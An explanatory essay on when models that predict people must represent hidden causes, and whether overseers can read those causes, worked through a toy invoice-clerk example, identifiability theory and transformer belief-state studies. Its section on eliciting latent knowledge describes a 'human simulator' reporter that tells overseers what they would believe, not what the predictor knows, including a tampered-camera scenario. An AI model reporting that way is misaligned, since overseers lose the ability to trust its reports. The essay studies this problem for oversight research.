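# Hidden causes in models that predict people: when a model must represent them, and whether an overseer can read them

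## The setting: people, a model that predicts them, and an overseer

A hidden cause of behaviour is something that influences what a person does but that an onlooker does not observe, such as private information, a belief, an aim, or a level of skill. For example, a chess player may leave a piece open to capture because she has never seen the tactic that wins it, but spectators see only her move. A model may predict what people will do next more accurately if it keeps track of such causes. Whether it must do so, what exactly it would then represent, and whether an overseer could read that from the model are largely questions for identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies what can be determined from data. These questions matter for AI safety because a model that tracks hidden causes could come to carry information that its overseers lack and would want.

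Researchers already build models to predict people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., 2026) presents Chiron, a language model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and data from published experiments. Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicts answers that the researchers held back. Its mean accuracy over 29 behavioural domains is 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for general-purpose frontier models. It also scores people on 109 psychological constructs, such as conscientiousness or anxiety, computing those scores from the network's internal state at the end of the record, without writing any text. An earlier model, Centaur, learned from trial-by-trial choices in psychology experiments. Ordinary language models also predict people, since people wrote much of the text they learn to continue.

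An accuracy of 0.5 leaves much about a person unexplained. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI stand-ins for particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views. Given these results, such models can have learned only so much about people so far. The question is still what a model must represent to the extent that it does predict people.

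### A clerk, a log and four variables

A clerk approves or rejects invoices. For 20% of vendors, the clerk has received a private warning, such as a phone call from a colleague. The clerk rejects each invoice from these vendors with probability 0.9, and each invoice from other vendors with probability 0.1. Given whether there was a warning about the vendor, the decisions are independent. A log records only the vendor and the decision for each invoice.

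- Z is the hidden cause: 1 if the clerk has had a warning about the vendor, 0 if not. P(Z = 1) = 0.2.
- B is the behaviour to predict: the clerk's decision on that vendor's next invoice. P(B = reject | Z = 1) = 0.9 and P(B = reject | Z = 0) = 0.1.
- X is the context, meaning everything the predictor receives as input before it makes a prediction. Here it is the log so far.
- O is what the overseer observes. Here it is the same log, so O = X.

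The predictor is a model that learns P(B | X), the probability of each decision given the log. No training example mentions a warning.

The example is deliberately simple. A real clerk would look at the invoice, but here the content of the invoices plays no part. Past decisions about a vendor are therefore related to the next one only through Z, so the vendor's log helps a predictor only by providing evidence about the warning. Each further decision strengthens or weakens that evidence.

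### What the overseer lacks

"The model knows something its overseer does not" can describe three different situations, which are easy to confuse because Z is missing from O in all of them.

One is an input gap, where X contains something that O does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the planet Neptune. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had observed it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. Formally, the telescope gives Galle's decision an input that the other astronomers lacked. The clerk's office has an input gap if the predictor reads both the log and the mailbox where warnings arrive, while the overseer reads only the log. The obvious fix, at least in principle, is to show the overseer the mailbox.

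In an inference gap, the predictor and the overseer have the same inputs, but only the predictor can draw the conclusion. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its camera and LiDAR (laser range-finding) feeds to a human. The human receives the same point cloud as the drone but cannot interpret it, while the drone may have a good estimate of the shapes around it. Cryptography provides an extreme case. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the key, although a short seed determines every bit. In the clerk example, this gap would arise if the log included free-text notes whose style shifted slightly after a warning and only the model detected the shift. More computation might help this overseer, as might an assistant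 that explains the notes, but more data would not help much.

In the trace-only case, neither party observes Z, and the inputs contain only its effects. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports omit sunshine, which influences what they contain. The clerk example as first stated is also of this type, as is a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas imagined an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network to predict the text. A linear classifier could then identify which of the three types of author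 wrote an article with 98% accuracy, using the network's internal state at the fifth token.

Real cases mix these. A model that reads a million emails has inputs its overseer will never finish reading, draws inferences the overseer could not draw, and still has only traces of what the senders wanted. The distinction still matters because extra inputs close an input gap, extra computation closes an inference gap, and neither helps beyond some point in the trace-only case.

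### The context sets the limit

That point has an exact form. The predictor computes its internal state, R, from X. So Z can affect R only by way of X, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. However large the network, its activations hold no more information about the warning than the log does. (A network's weights also carry information from training. If the training data included records on this very vendor, those records count as part of X.)

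Suppose two vendors have the same log, a rejection, an approval and a rejection, but the clerk has been warned about only one of them. The predictor receives the same input for both vendors, so its activations are the same. A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to extract a variable from activations, so no probe can tell the two vendors apart. "The model encodes the hidden cause" is therefore usually a loose way of saying that the model holds evidence about the cause, and the context limits how strong that evidence can be. The exception is when the input gap is so wide that X includes Z itself.

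Chiron's trait scores are an example of this outside the toy. According to Ye and colleagues, they correlate with people's self-reports at 0.390 on average, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for frontier models. A correlation of 0.390 corresponds to about 15% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance may come from errors in the model and some from errors in the self-reports. Some is probably there because a person's essays or Reddit posts don't contain enough information to determine how anxious the person is, in which case that part can't be predicted from the same text even with a better model.

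Computation can increase the information that an observer with limited modelling power can extract from data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of this usable information and shows that it can violate the data processing inequality. Finzi and colleagues likewise treat the idea that deterministic processing adds no information as a paradox, since mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms and game-playing programs learn strong play from the rules alone. Both points are right, and they concern the inference gap, because a network may turn evidence that was useless to the overseer into evidence that a simple probe can pick up. The inequality still applies in the trace-only case, since the network cannot add evidence about this vendor that the log never contained.

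### Decodable, used, reported

If the log contains evidence about Z, three separate claims about the network are possible. The evidence is *decodable* if a classifier can extract it from the activations. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it. It is *reported* if the network outputs it in response to a question about Z. Much confusion comes from showing that evidence is decodable and then writing as if this also showed that it is used and reported.

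A model may hardly use information that a probe can decode from it, as Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A probe could also extract the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Yet deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while cutting a random link reduced it by 0.014. However, when the researchers intervened on the inputs to the attention mechanism instead, they found that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so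 whether information counts as unused depends on the intervention.

A network can also use a variable that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds this in image models that count objects. Swapping certain internal states in their middle layers flips the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from those states. A probe's failure to find a variable is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it. Andreas's encyclopedia network passes both the probing test and the intervention test. Setting its initial internal state to the average for one type of author made it produce that author's propositions 89% of the time.

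As for reports, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight language models on about 1,700 factual questions. It measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. By this measure, scores from a probe on the models' internal states beat the best scores from their outputs by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% to 57% across models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

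*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open-weight models could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. However, simple classifiers that used only short word sequences also separated the texts well. A probe can often recover from a model's activations what a classifier can recover from the input, so a successful probe may reveal more about the text than about the model.

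### Observing, intervening and identifiability

Observing a variable means learning its value without changing it, while intervening means setting that value from outside. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate the difference with umbrellas, since open umbrellas are a sign of rain but closing them does not stop it. In the clerk's office, a rejection is evidence of a warning, unless a manager ordered the clerk to reject that invoice. Testing whether a network uses some information also requires an intervention, in this case on the network. Sharma and colleagues had to cut a link to find out what depended on it.

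A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the data distribution and satisfies the stated assumptions. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show how this fails in factor analysis, the classical method for finding a few hidden factors behind many measurements. The model is x = Lz + noise, where z holds the hidden factors and the matrix L gives each factor's contribution to each measurement. If the factors are independent standard normal variables, rotating z and undoing the rotation in L leaves the distribution of x unchanged. Infinitely many versions of the factors therefore fit equally well, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The log has a milder form of this problem. The clerk may have had a private warning about a fifth of the vendors, or a fifth of the vendors may send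 shoddy invoices that the clerk notices. With the same probabilities, both explanations produce the same log. Extra assumptions, or data from changed conditions, can rule out some explanations, and identifiability theorems state which ones.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a predictor to report honestly on something its overseer cannot check, when the predictor has good evidence about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a predictor that takes in camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans are too complicated for a human to follow. If the camera will show a diamond only because somebody has tampered with the camera, a predictor that gets the picture right for that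 reason must somehow reflect the tampering internally, while the human sees only a diamond.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge first proposes adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation, and training it on questions that humans can answer with confidence. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The honest reporter, called the direct translator, translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers where humans are right, so they have identical loss, and it is not obvious which one training would produce. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

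In the clerk's office as described, the predictor and overseer have the same log, so the best estimate of the probability of a warning is the same for both. The two reporters would therefore always give the same answers, provided the overseer reasons correctly. Their answers would differ once the predictor gets the mailbox, or once the overseer misjudges what a run of rejections implies. Friedl and colleagues note that the 2021 report does not specify for whom the knowledge is latent. They take it to be latent for the party asking the questions, since training feedback cannot depend directly on what that party does not observe. They also prove that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest model.

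### Where the question comes from

Most parts of this setting date from 2021. In February, Schölkopf and colleagues presented causal representation learning, the task of discovering causal variables from raw data such as pixels, as a central problem for AI. Much work on causality assumes that these variables have already been supplied. In November, *A FLI postdoctoral grant application* (PabloAMC, 2021) proposed modelling human preferences in a causal model, and follow-up proposals named causal representation learning as the tool. The ELK report came out in December. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the hard part as learning a translation between the AI's picture of the world and a human one.

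That is close to an identifiability question, since the issue is whether anything in the training data determines the right translation. More recently, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) takes a similar approach to preferences. It recasts in causal terms the usual way of learning what people want from their choices between a language model's answers, and it lists confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent difficulties. Such a factor influences both what a user asks and which answer the user prefers, so it is a Z that the preference data may leave out.

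## When accurate prediction requires tracking a hidden cause

How much of a hidden cause an accurate predictor has to track follows from elementary probability. The forecast splits into one term for each value z that the hidden cause can take:

p(b | x) = Σ_z p(b | z, x) p(z | x)

Here p(b | z, x) is the probability of behaviour b from a person with record x and hidden cause z, and p(z | x) is the probability of that hidden cause given the record. An optimal predictor outputs the left-hand side. It need not compute either factor on the right separately, but if two contexts give different sums, its internal state must differ between them.

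In the clerk's office, p(b | z, x) does not depend on the log, since the clerk rejects with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.1 otherwise. If q is the probability of a warning given the log, the forecast probability of a rejection is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Before any decision, q is 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. A rejection is nine times as likely with a warning as without one, so by Bayes' rule each rejection multiplies the odds by nine and each approval divides them by nine. One rejection raises the odds to 9 to 4 (q = 0.69), and a second raises them to 81 to 4 (q = 0.95).

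| Log for the vendor | Rejections minus approvals | q | Forecast of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| reject | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| reject, reject | 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| approve | −1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| reject, approve | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| reject, approve, reject | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The forecast here is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the probability of a warning, so each forecast corresponds to exactly one value of q. Anyone who knows the clerk's two rejection rates can recover q by subtracting 0.1 from the forecast and dividing by 0.8. The optimal predictor must therefore represent q, and the overseer can find it without a probe.

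### A count that does the same work

After r rejections and a approvals, the odds of a warning are 9^(r − a) to 4. The order of the decisions drops out, and so does the length of the log. The difference d = r − a is therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the context that loses nothing useful for predicting the future. In terms of d, the forecast is

0.1 + 0.8 · 9^d / (4 + 9^d)

A model could predict as well as any model can by storing the integer d and looking up the forecast in a table. It would have no separate variable for the warning and would not compute the probability that the clerk has had one. A probe could still recover q from its activations, because each value of d corresponds to exactly one value of q.

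To predict optimally, the model's internal state must therefore distinguish logs that have different optimal forecasts, but it can do so in any format. The architecture and training determine whether it uses a probability, a count or some combination of features. A count would have no label linking it to warnings, and whether behavioural data can identify a single hidden cause is a separate question. In this example, the model must track the hidden cause only in the sense that it must distinguish logs to the extent that their evidence about the cause affects the forecast.

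### When the requirement holds

An optimal predictor needs to track a hidden cause only if four conditions hold: the cause varies, it leaves traces in the context, it changes future behaviour beyond what is already visible, and predicting that change lowers the training loss.

Suppose the clerk has had a warning about every vendor. The forecast is then 0.9 for every vendor, whatever the log contains. The warnings still cause nearly all of the clerk's rejections, but the predictor doesn't need to track them because they don't vary. Similarly, a model trained on one community whose members all share a belief can treat the effects of that belief as part of how people generally behave.

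If someone wipes the log every night, some vendors have a warning and others don't, but the warnings leave no trace. The best morning forecast for every vendor is then 0.26, the average over vendors with and without a warning.

The third condition fails for a clerk who uses judgement on a vendor's first invoice and afterwards repeats the previous decision with probability 0.95. A warning affects the first decision, so the log contains evidence about whether there was one. A warning is 69% likely given the log "reject, approve" and 3% likely given "approve, approve". But the probability that the clerk rejects the next invoice is 0.05 after either log, because it depends only on the last decision. An optimal predictor can therefore treat the two logs as the same.

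Hidden states that produce identical behaviour also fail this condition. Suppose half the warnings come from an honest colleague and half from a competitor who wants the vendor shut out, and the clerk rejects 90% of invoices either way. The two kinds of warning look the same in the logs, so a predictor can merge them without losing accuracy. Unfortunately, the overseer would probably care most about this distinction.

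Whether a model benefits from tracking the hidden cause also depends on the training loss. If the clerk rejected only 40% of invoices from vendors with a warning, approval would always be the more likely decision, and a model scored only on its top guess would gain nothing from reading the log. Language models usually train on log loss, which penalises a wrong probability even when the top guess is right. In the original example, ignoring a single logged decision raises the loss on the next forecast by 0.19 bits, which is a large penalty. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and it may never learn a hidden cause that would reduce its loss by only a thousandth of a bit.

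These conditions apply to perfect predictors. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a version for imperfect ones, using agents that bet on whether a future event will happen. An agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable chance of winning and its own, as a fraction of the best achievable chance. Take the logs "reject, reject" and "approve, reject", which end in the same decision but have correct forecasts of 0.86 and 0.26. An agent whose memory merges them has to bet the same way after both. If one probability is at least γ above one half and the other at least γ below it, the agent's average regret on the pair is at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). Here γ is 0.24, so the agent loses on average at least 32% of its achievable success. An agent with lower average regret on this pair must distinguish the two logs in memory.

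The bound applies only to distinctions that the bets test, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must keep any others. Bets at even odds reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same optimal bets. Bets against lotteries with a range of known odds recover the probabilities themselves. Log loss is more like the lotteries in this respect, because only the true probabilities minimise it.

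### Belief states and minimal predictive states

The clerk's warnings never change, but many hidden causes do. People learn things, change their minds and get tired. The standard model for this is a hidden Markov model, in which a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. A belief state is the set of probabilities over the hidden states that an ideal observer would hold after seeing the context. If the row vector η holds these probabilities, then after token x the new belief state is

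η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by T^(x) accounts for both the evidence in the token and any change of state, and dividing by the denominator makes the result sum to one. For the clerk, T^(reject) has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula turns (0.2, 0.8) into (0.69, 0.31), as before.

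A belief state can contain more than the next forecast. Suppose there are three types of vendor, whose invoices the clerk rejects with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. An observer who is certain that a vendor is the middle type forecasts a rejection with probability 0.5, and so does an observer who is evenly split between the two outer types. After a rejection, the first observer's forecast is still 0.5, while the second's rises to 0.82. A predictor that kept only its current forecast couldn't distinguish these two cases, so its next forecast would be wrong in at least one of them.

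Belief states can also be finer than prediction requires, as with the honest colleague and the competitor. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, therefore defines states without reference to hidden causes. Two contexts belong to the same state if each possible future has the same probability after both. These minimal predictive states are the coarsest summary of the context that keeps all the information useful for prediction. The clerk's office has two hidden states but an unlimited number of predictive states, one for each value of d. Predicting a process often takes more states than generating it, because the predictor must also track its uncertainty about the hidden state.

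### Belief states in trained transformers

None of this guarantees that gradient descent will find such a summary, or that a simple probe could read it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers to predict the next token of sequences from known hidden Markov models, so they could compute the correct belief state for every input. They recorded activations in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and used linear regression to map them to the belief states.

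One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues used regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional final residual stream where the activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs, the pattern also appeared in the rest.

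A regression with 64 inputs might produce a convincing pattern from almost any data, so the researchers ran a shuffled control, randomly reassigning the same belief states to contexts. The regression then mapped every context to the centre of the triangle. The fractal in the main result therefore came from a real correspondence between contexts and activations.

In Mess3, the next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the belief states, so a network that represented only its own output could produce a similar picture. The clerk example has the same ambiguity. The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who joins partway through has to work out the position in the cycle as well as remember the bits. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same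 forecast for the next token, so the geometry of its belief states differs from that of its next-token probabilities.

For RRXOR, Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched those between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next output. Their explanation is that a distinction irrelevant to the next token may matter to a later one, and training penalises errors there too.

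This is good evidence that the belief states can be decoded, in the form that theory predicted. The experiments didn't intervene on the activations, so they don't show that the network uses these states. A perfect predictor also doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, whereas a belief state for natural language would have far more dimensions than any residual stream. A language model would have to compress it, and the theory for perfect predictors doesn't determine what it would drop.

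Shai and colleagues also suggest that the framework could extend to people by treating different users as separate processes mixed together in the training data. A model then has to infer from context both which process it is reading and what state that process is in. Inferring the clerk's warning is an example of the first, because the warning stays fixed for each vendor, while inferring a user's passing mood would be an example of the second.

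### How the networks do the updating

The update formula is recursive, as each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all the tokens in a context in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 handle this. Attention, the component that moves information between positions, started from the average belief and added a separate correction for each earlier token, with weights that shrank exponentially with distance. This produced a fractal with the wrong shape, which the layer's second component, a small feedforward network, then bent into nearly the correct one. The researchers could predict the attention weights and the intermediate fractal from the equations for the process.

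*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the clerk's office example. The models saw groups of three tokens in random order. One token gave the value of a common cause, plus or minus, and the other two gave the values of its effects. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the tokens came from. An ideal observer who has seen only effects adds up the evidence about the cause in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In the 0.9 alphabet, each effect adds or subtracts log 9, as each of the clerk's decisions does. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 models of about 4,000 parameters each. In one alphabet, they never trained the model to predict the cause after both effects.

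Unexpectedly, the models represented the sign of the evidence separately from its strength. After attention, one direction in the residual stream held the sign (positive, negative, or zero if the two effects disagreed) but not whether one effect or two supported it. The number of effects seen changed the overall length of the activation vector, and the normalisation step before the output turned this change into a stronger forecast. A probe of the sign direction alone would not have measured the model's confidence.

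Mohammadpour and Franke also intervened by adding fixed amounts along the sign direction after one effect had appeared. The forecasts for the cause and the other effect shifted together roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which is evidence that the models use this variable as well as represent it. The mechanism also worked in the alphabet with the missing training cases, though the forecasts there were less confident than they should have been. Unlike in the clerk's office, the common cause appeared as a token in these data, so the models were trained on it directly. The researchers also note that their setup can't establish the precise causal role of the parent variable.

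### Why the final layer may lack a belief state

A theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these findings. The paper defines a belief state as any vector from which one could sample the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. Such a vector is a sufficient statistic for the future, so the clerk's count d would qualify. The paper proves that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in its final representation, the vector from which it computes its output.

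The proof uses a language with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can give A and B the same final vector. Once C arrives, the predictor reads the whole prefix again, AC or BC, and produces a different vector for each. It never makes an avoidable error, even though its vector after the first letter contained nothing about how the sequence would end.

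A recurrent network carries a single state forward and cannot recover what that state loses. A transformer's attention can go back to earlier tokens at any time. As Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, the transformer therefore has no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary at every step.

The theorem is compatible with the experiments. It shows that some perfect predictor lacks a belief state in its final vector, but it doesn't establish what training usually produces. The RRXOR network also fits the theorem fairly well. Shai and colleagues found its belief states only after joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, not in the final layer or any other single layer. Hu and colleagues describe this as a non-compact representation of belief states.

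Even the joined layers need not differ between the two sequences at every position. If the sequences are ACDA and BCDB, every layer could compute the same thing at C in both, provided that attention at D looks back to the first letter. A transformer only has to distinguish the two cases once a prediction depends on the difference. In a log that mixes many vendors, a model could wait to summarise one vendor's decisions until that vendor's name comes up again. A probe for the warning might then fail at most positions in the log but succeed at the name.

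Changing the training objective can guarantee a compact summary. Hu and colleagues use the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA to show that forecasting several future tokens separately is not enough. After D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B, so the separate forecasts are identical even though D means that the two letters match and S means that they differ. Hu and colleagues' model adds a second encoder that reads the end of the text, and it learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. Teoh and colleagues instead train the network to predict its own next final vector from the current one and the next token. Perfect success on either objective implies that the final vector is a sufficient statistic for the future, which ordinary next-token training does not guarantee.

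### Agents that cope with every change

When the test data come from the same process as the training data, as they have so far, a predictor can be perfect and still have the causes wrong. Suppose a second clerk never receives warnings but reads the vendor's log before each decision and, out of habit, rejects with probability 0.1 + 0.8 · 9^d / (4 + 9^d). That probability is the optimal forecast for the first clerk, so both clerks produce any given log with the same probability, and the same predictor is perfect for both.

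Suppose a manager now orders the clerk to reject a new vendor's first invoice. The order is no evidence of a warning, so the probability that the first clerk rejects the next invoice stays at 0.26. For the second clerk, the probability rises to 0.65 because the rejection is now in the log. A predictor must distinguish between the two clerks to be accurate after such orders.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, its decisions determine the causal model of that environment. This model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, for every variable upstream of the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

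The assumptions are strong:

- The agent makes a decision that does not affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. Forecasting qualifies, as long as the clerk never sees the forecast.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some changes call for a different decision.
- The environment's variables include all common causes, whether or not the agent observes them.
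- The agent is optimal under every local intervention, meaning one that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such interventions. It knows which change has occurred.

The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, in which some variable happens to make no difference to expected utility.

The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a new vendor's first invoice is more likely to be approved or rejected. With probability m, an experimenter gives the first clerk a warning about every vendor, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of a rejection is 0.9m + 0.26(1 − m), which passes one half at m = 0.375. An optimal agent switches from "approve" to "reject" at that point, which gives an equation relating the rejection rate with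 a warning to the ordinary rejection rate. Enough of these mixtures give enough equations to recover the whole model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off, and weak causal links may be missing.

The theorem does not cover a predictor tested on a single distribution, because such a predictor supplies none of these switching points. It gives one forecast per log, and both clerks are consistent with all of its forecasts. Richens and Everitt make the same point about classifiers. A model with enough examples can learn the joint distribution of features and labels perfectly, but that distribution usually does not determine whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels. They add that an incentive to learn the causal model does not help if the causal model cannot be identified from the training data.

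Large language models are somewhere in between. Their training text covers many offices, and some of it describes managers overruling clerks. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much. The theorem shows that a causal model can be recovered from the agent's decisions under all the changes taken together, but not that the activations contain a readable copy.

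Several extensions relax the assumptions. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) notes that requiring decisions not to affect the environment rules out most real applications. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result without this requirement and applies it to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

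*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes of goal instead of changes of environment. It shows that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, we can infer from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. This second result doesn't directly apply to next-token predictors, which output probabilities instead of choosing actions. Coping with new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments, because the agent doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it doesn't cover hidden causes. Nayebi's bounds address this gap, and they require only low average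 regret, whereas Richens and colleagues assume a limit on worst-case regret.

An overseer might ask whether the clerk would have approved a particular rejected invoice if the warning had never come. Nayebi shows that probabilities under interventions do not in general settle questions of this kind, so a model could predict the effect of every intervention and still leave the answer open. Here, the clerk rejects 90% of invoices with a warning and 10% without one, but the share that the clerk would reject either way could be anything from 0 to 10%.

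## Which hidden causes behavioural data can identify

The overseer needed the clerk's two rejection rates, 0.9 and 0.1, to turn a forecast of 0.65 into a 69% probability of a warning. The log does not list these rates, so an overseer who has only the log must estimate them, and the share of vendors with a warning, from the clerk's decisions. Whether this is possible depends on how many decisions the log contains per vendor, and some questions about the clerk cannot be answered from the log, however long it gets.

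### Identifiable up to what

Let θ stand for a complete explanation of the data: which hidden causes there are, how often each takes each value, and how they affect behaviour. Let P_θ be the distribution of observations that θ produces. If P_θ = P_θ′, no amount of data of that kind can separate the two explanations. Strict identifiability requires that this never happens for two different explanations in the allowed set. Few useful models meet that standard, so most theorems fix an equivalence relation ~ and prove that

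P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

The model is then identifiable up to ~. Some common versions are:

- Up to relabelling: the data determine the hidden groups or factors, but not their names or order.
- Up to elementwise transformation: the data determine each factor, but on an arbitrary scale, which may be unevenly stretched or reversed.
- Up to linear transformation: each recovered factor may be a weighted sum of the true ones.
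- As a block: the data separate a group of factors from the rest, but not the factors within the group from one another.

If the observations are a function of hidden factors, x = f(z), then x also equals f(m⁻¹(m(z))) for any invertible transformation m, as Moran and Aragam point out. The factors m(z) with the function f∘m⁻¹ therefore fit the data exactly as well as z with f. An assumption helps identify the hidden factors only if it excludes some of these alternatives, either by ruling out the function f∘m⁻¹ or by ruling out the distribution of m(z).

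Even fully recovering the factors may not show how they influence one another, because a joint distribution usually does not determine which variable causes which.

### Two decisions per vendor, then three

Suppose the log covers millions of vendors but has only two decisions for each. It then shows only how often a vendor gets zero, one or two rejections. With the true values (a 20% share of warnings and rejection rates of 0.9 and 0.1), these frequencies are 65%, 18% and 17%. A 30% share with rates of about 0.749 and 0.050 gives exactly the same frequencies.

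Any share from about 16% to about 40% fits, given suitable rates. At the lower end the clerk always rejects after a warning, and at the upper end the clerk never rejects without one. All these explanations give the same forecast for the second decision, but they imply different probabilities of a warning. After one rejection, the forecast probability of another is 65% under both sets of values above, while the probability of a warning is 69% under one and 86% under the other. Even if a predictor's forecasts were perfect on these data, the overseer could not use them to work out how likely a warning is.

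*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains the failure by counting unknowns. With N yes-or-no decisions per vendor, the data provide N independent frequencies. A mixture of G types of vendor has G rejection rates and G − 1 shares, which makes 2G − 1 unknowns. The mixture is therefore identifiable only if N ≥ 2G − 1, so two types require at least three decisions per vendor. Teicher proved in 1961 that this condition is also sufficient.

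A third decision does separate the rivals. The probability of three rejections is about 0.147 with the true values and about 0.126 with the 30% share. The overseer can even solve for the answer. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that a vendor's first decision, first two decisions and first three decisions are all rejections. The two rejection rates are the solutions of a quadratic equation t² = st − p. Averaging this equation over vendors gives m₂ = sm₁ − p, and multiplying it by t before averaging gives m₃ = sm₂ − pm₁. Therefore

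s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) and p = sm₁ − m₂

Here m₁ = 0.26, m₂ = 0.17 and m₃ = 0.1466, so s = 1 and p = 0.09. The equation t² = t − 0.09 has the solutions 0.9 and 0.1. Since the average rejection rate is 0.26, the group with the 0.9 rate must have a 20% share.

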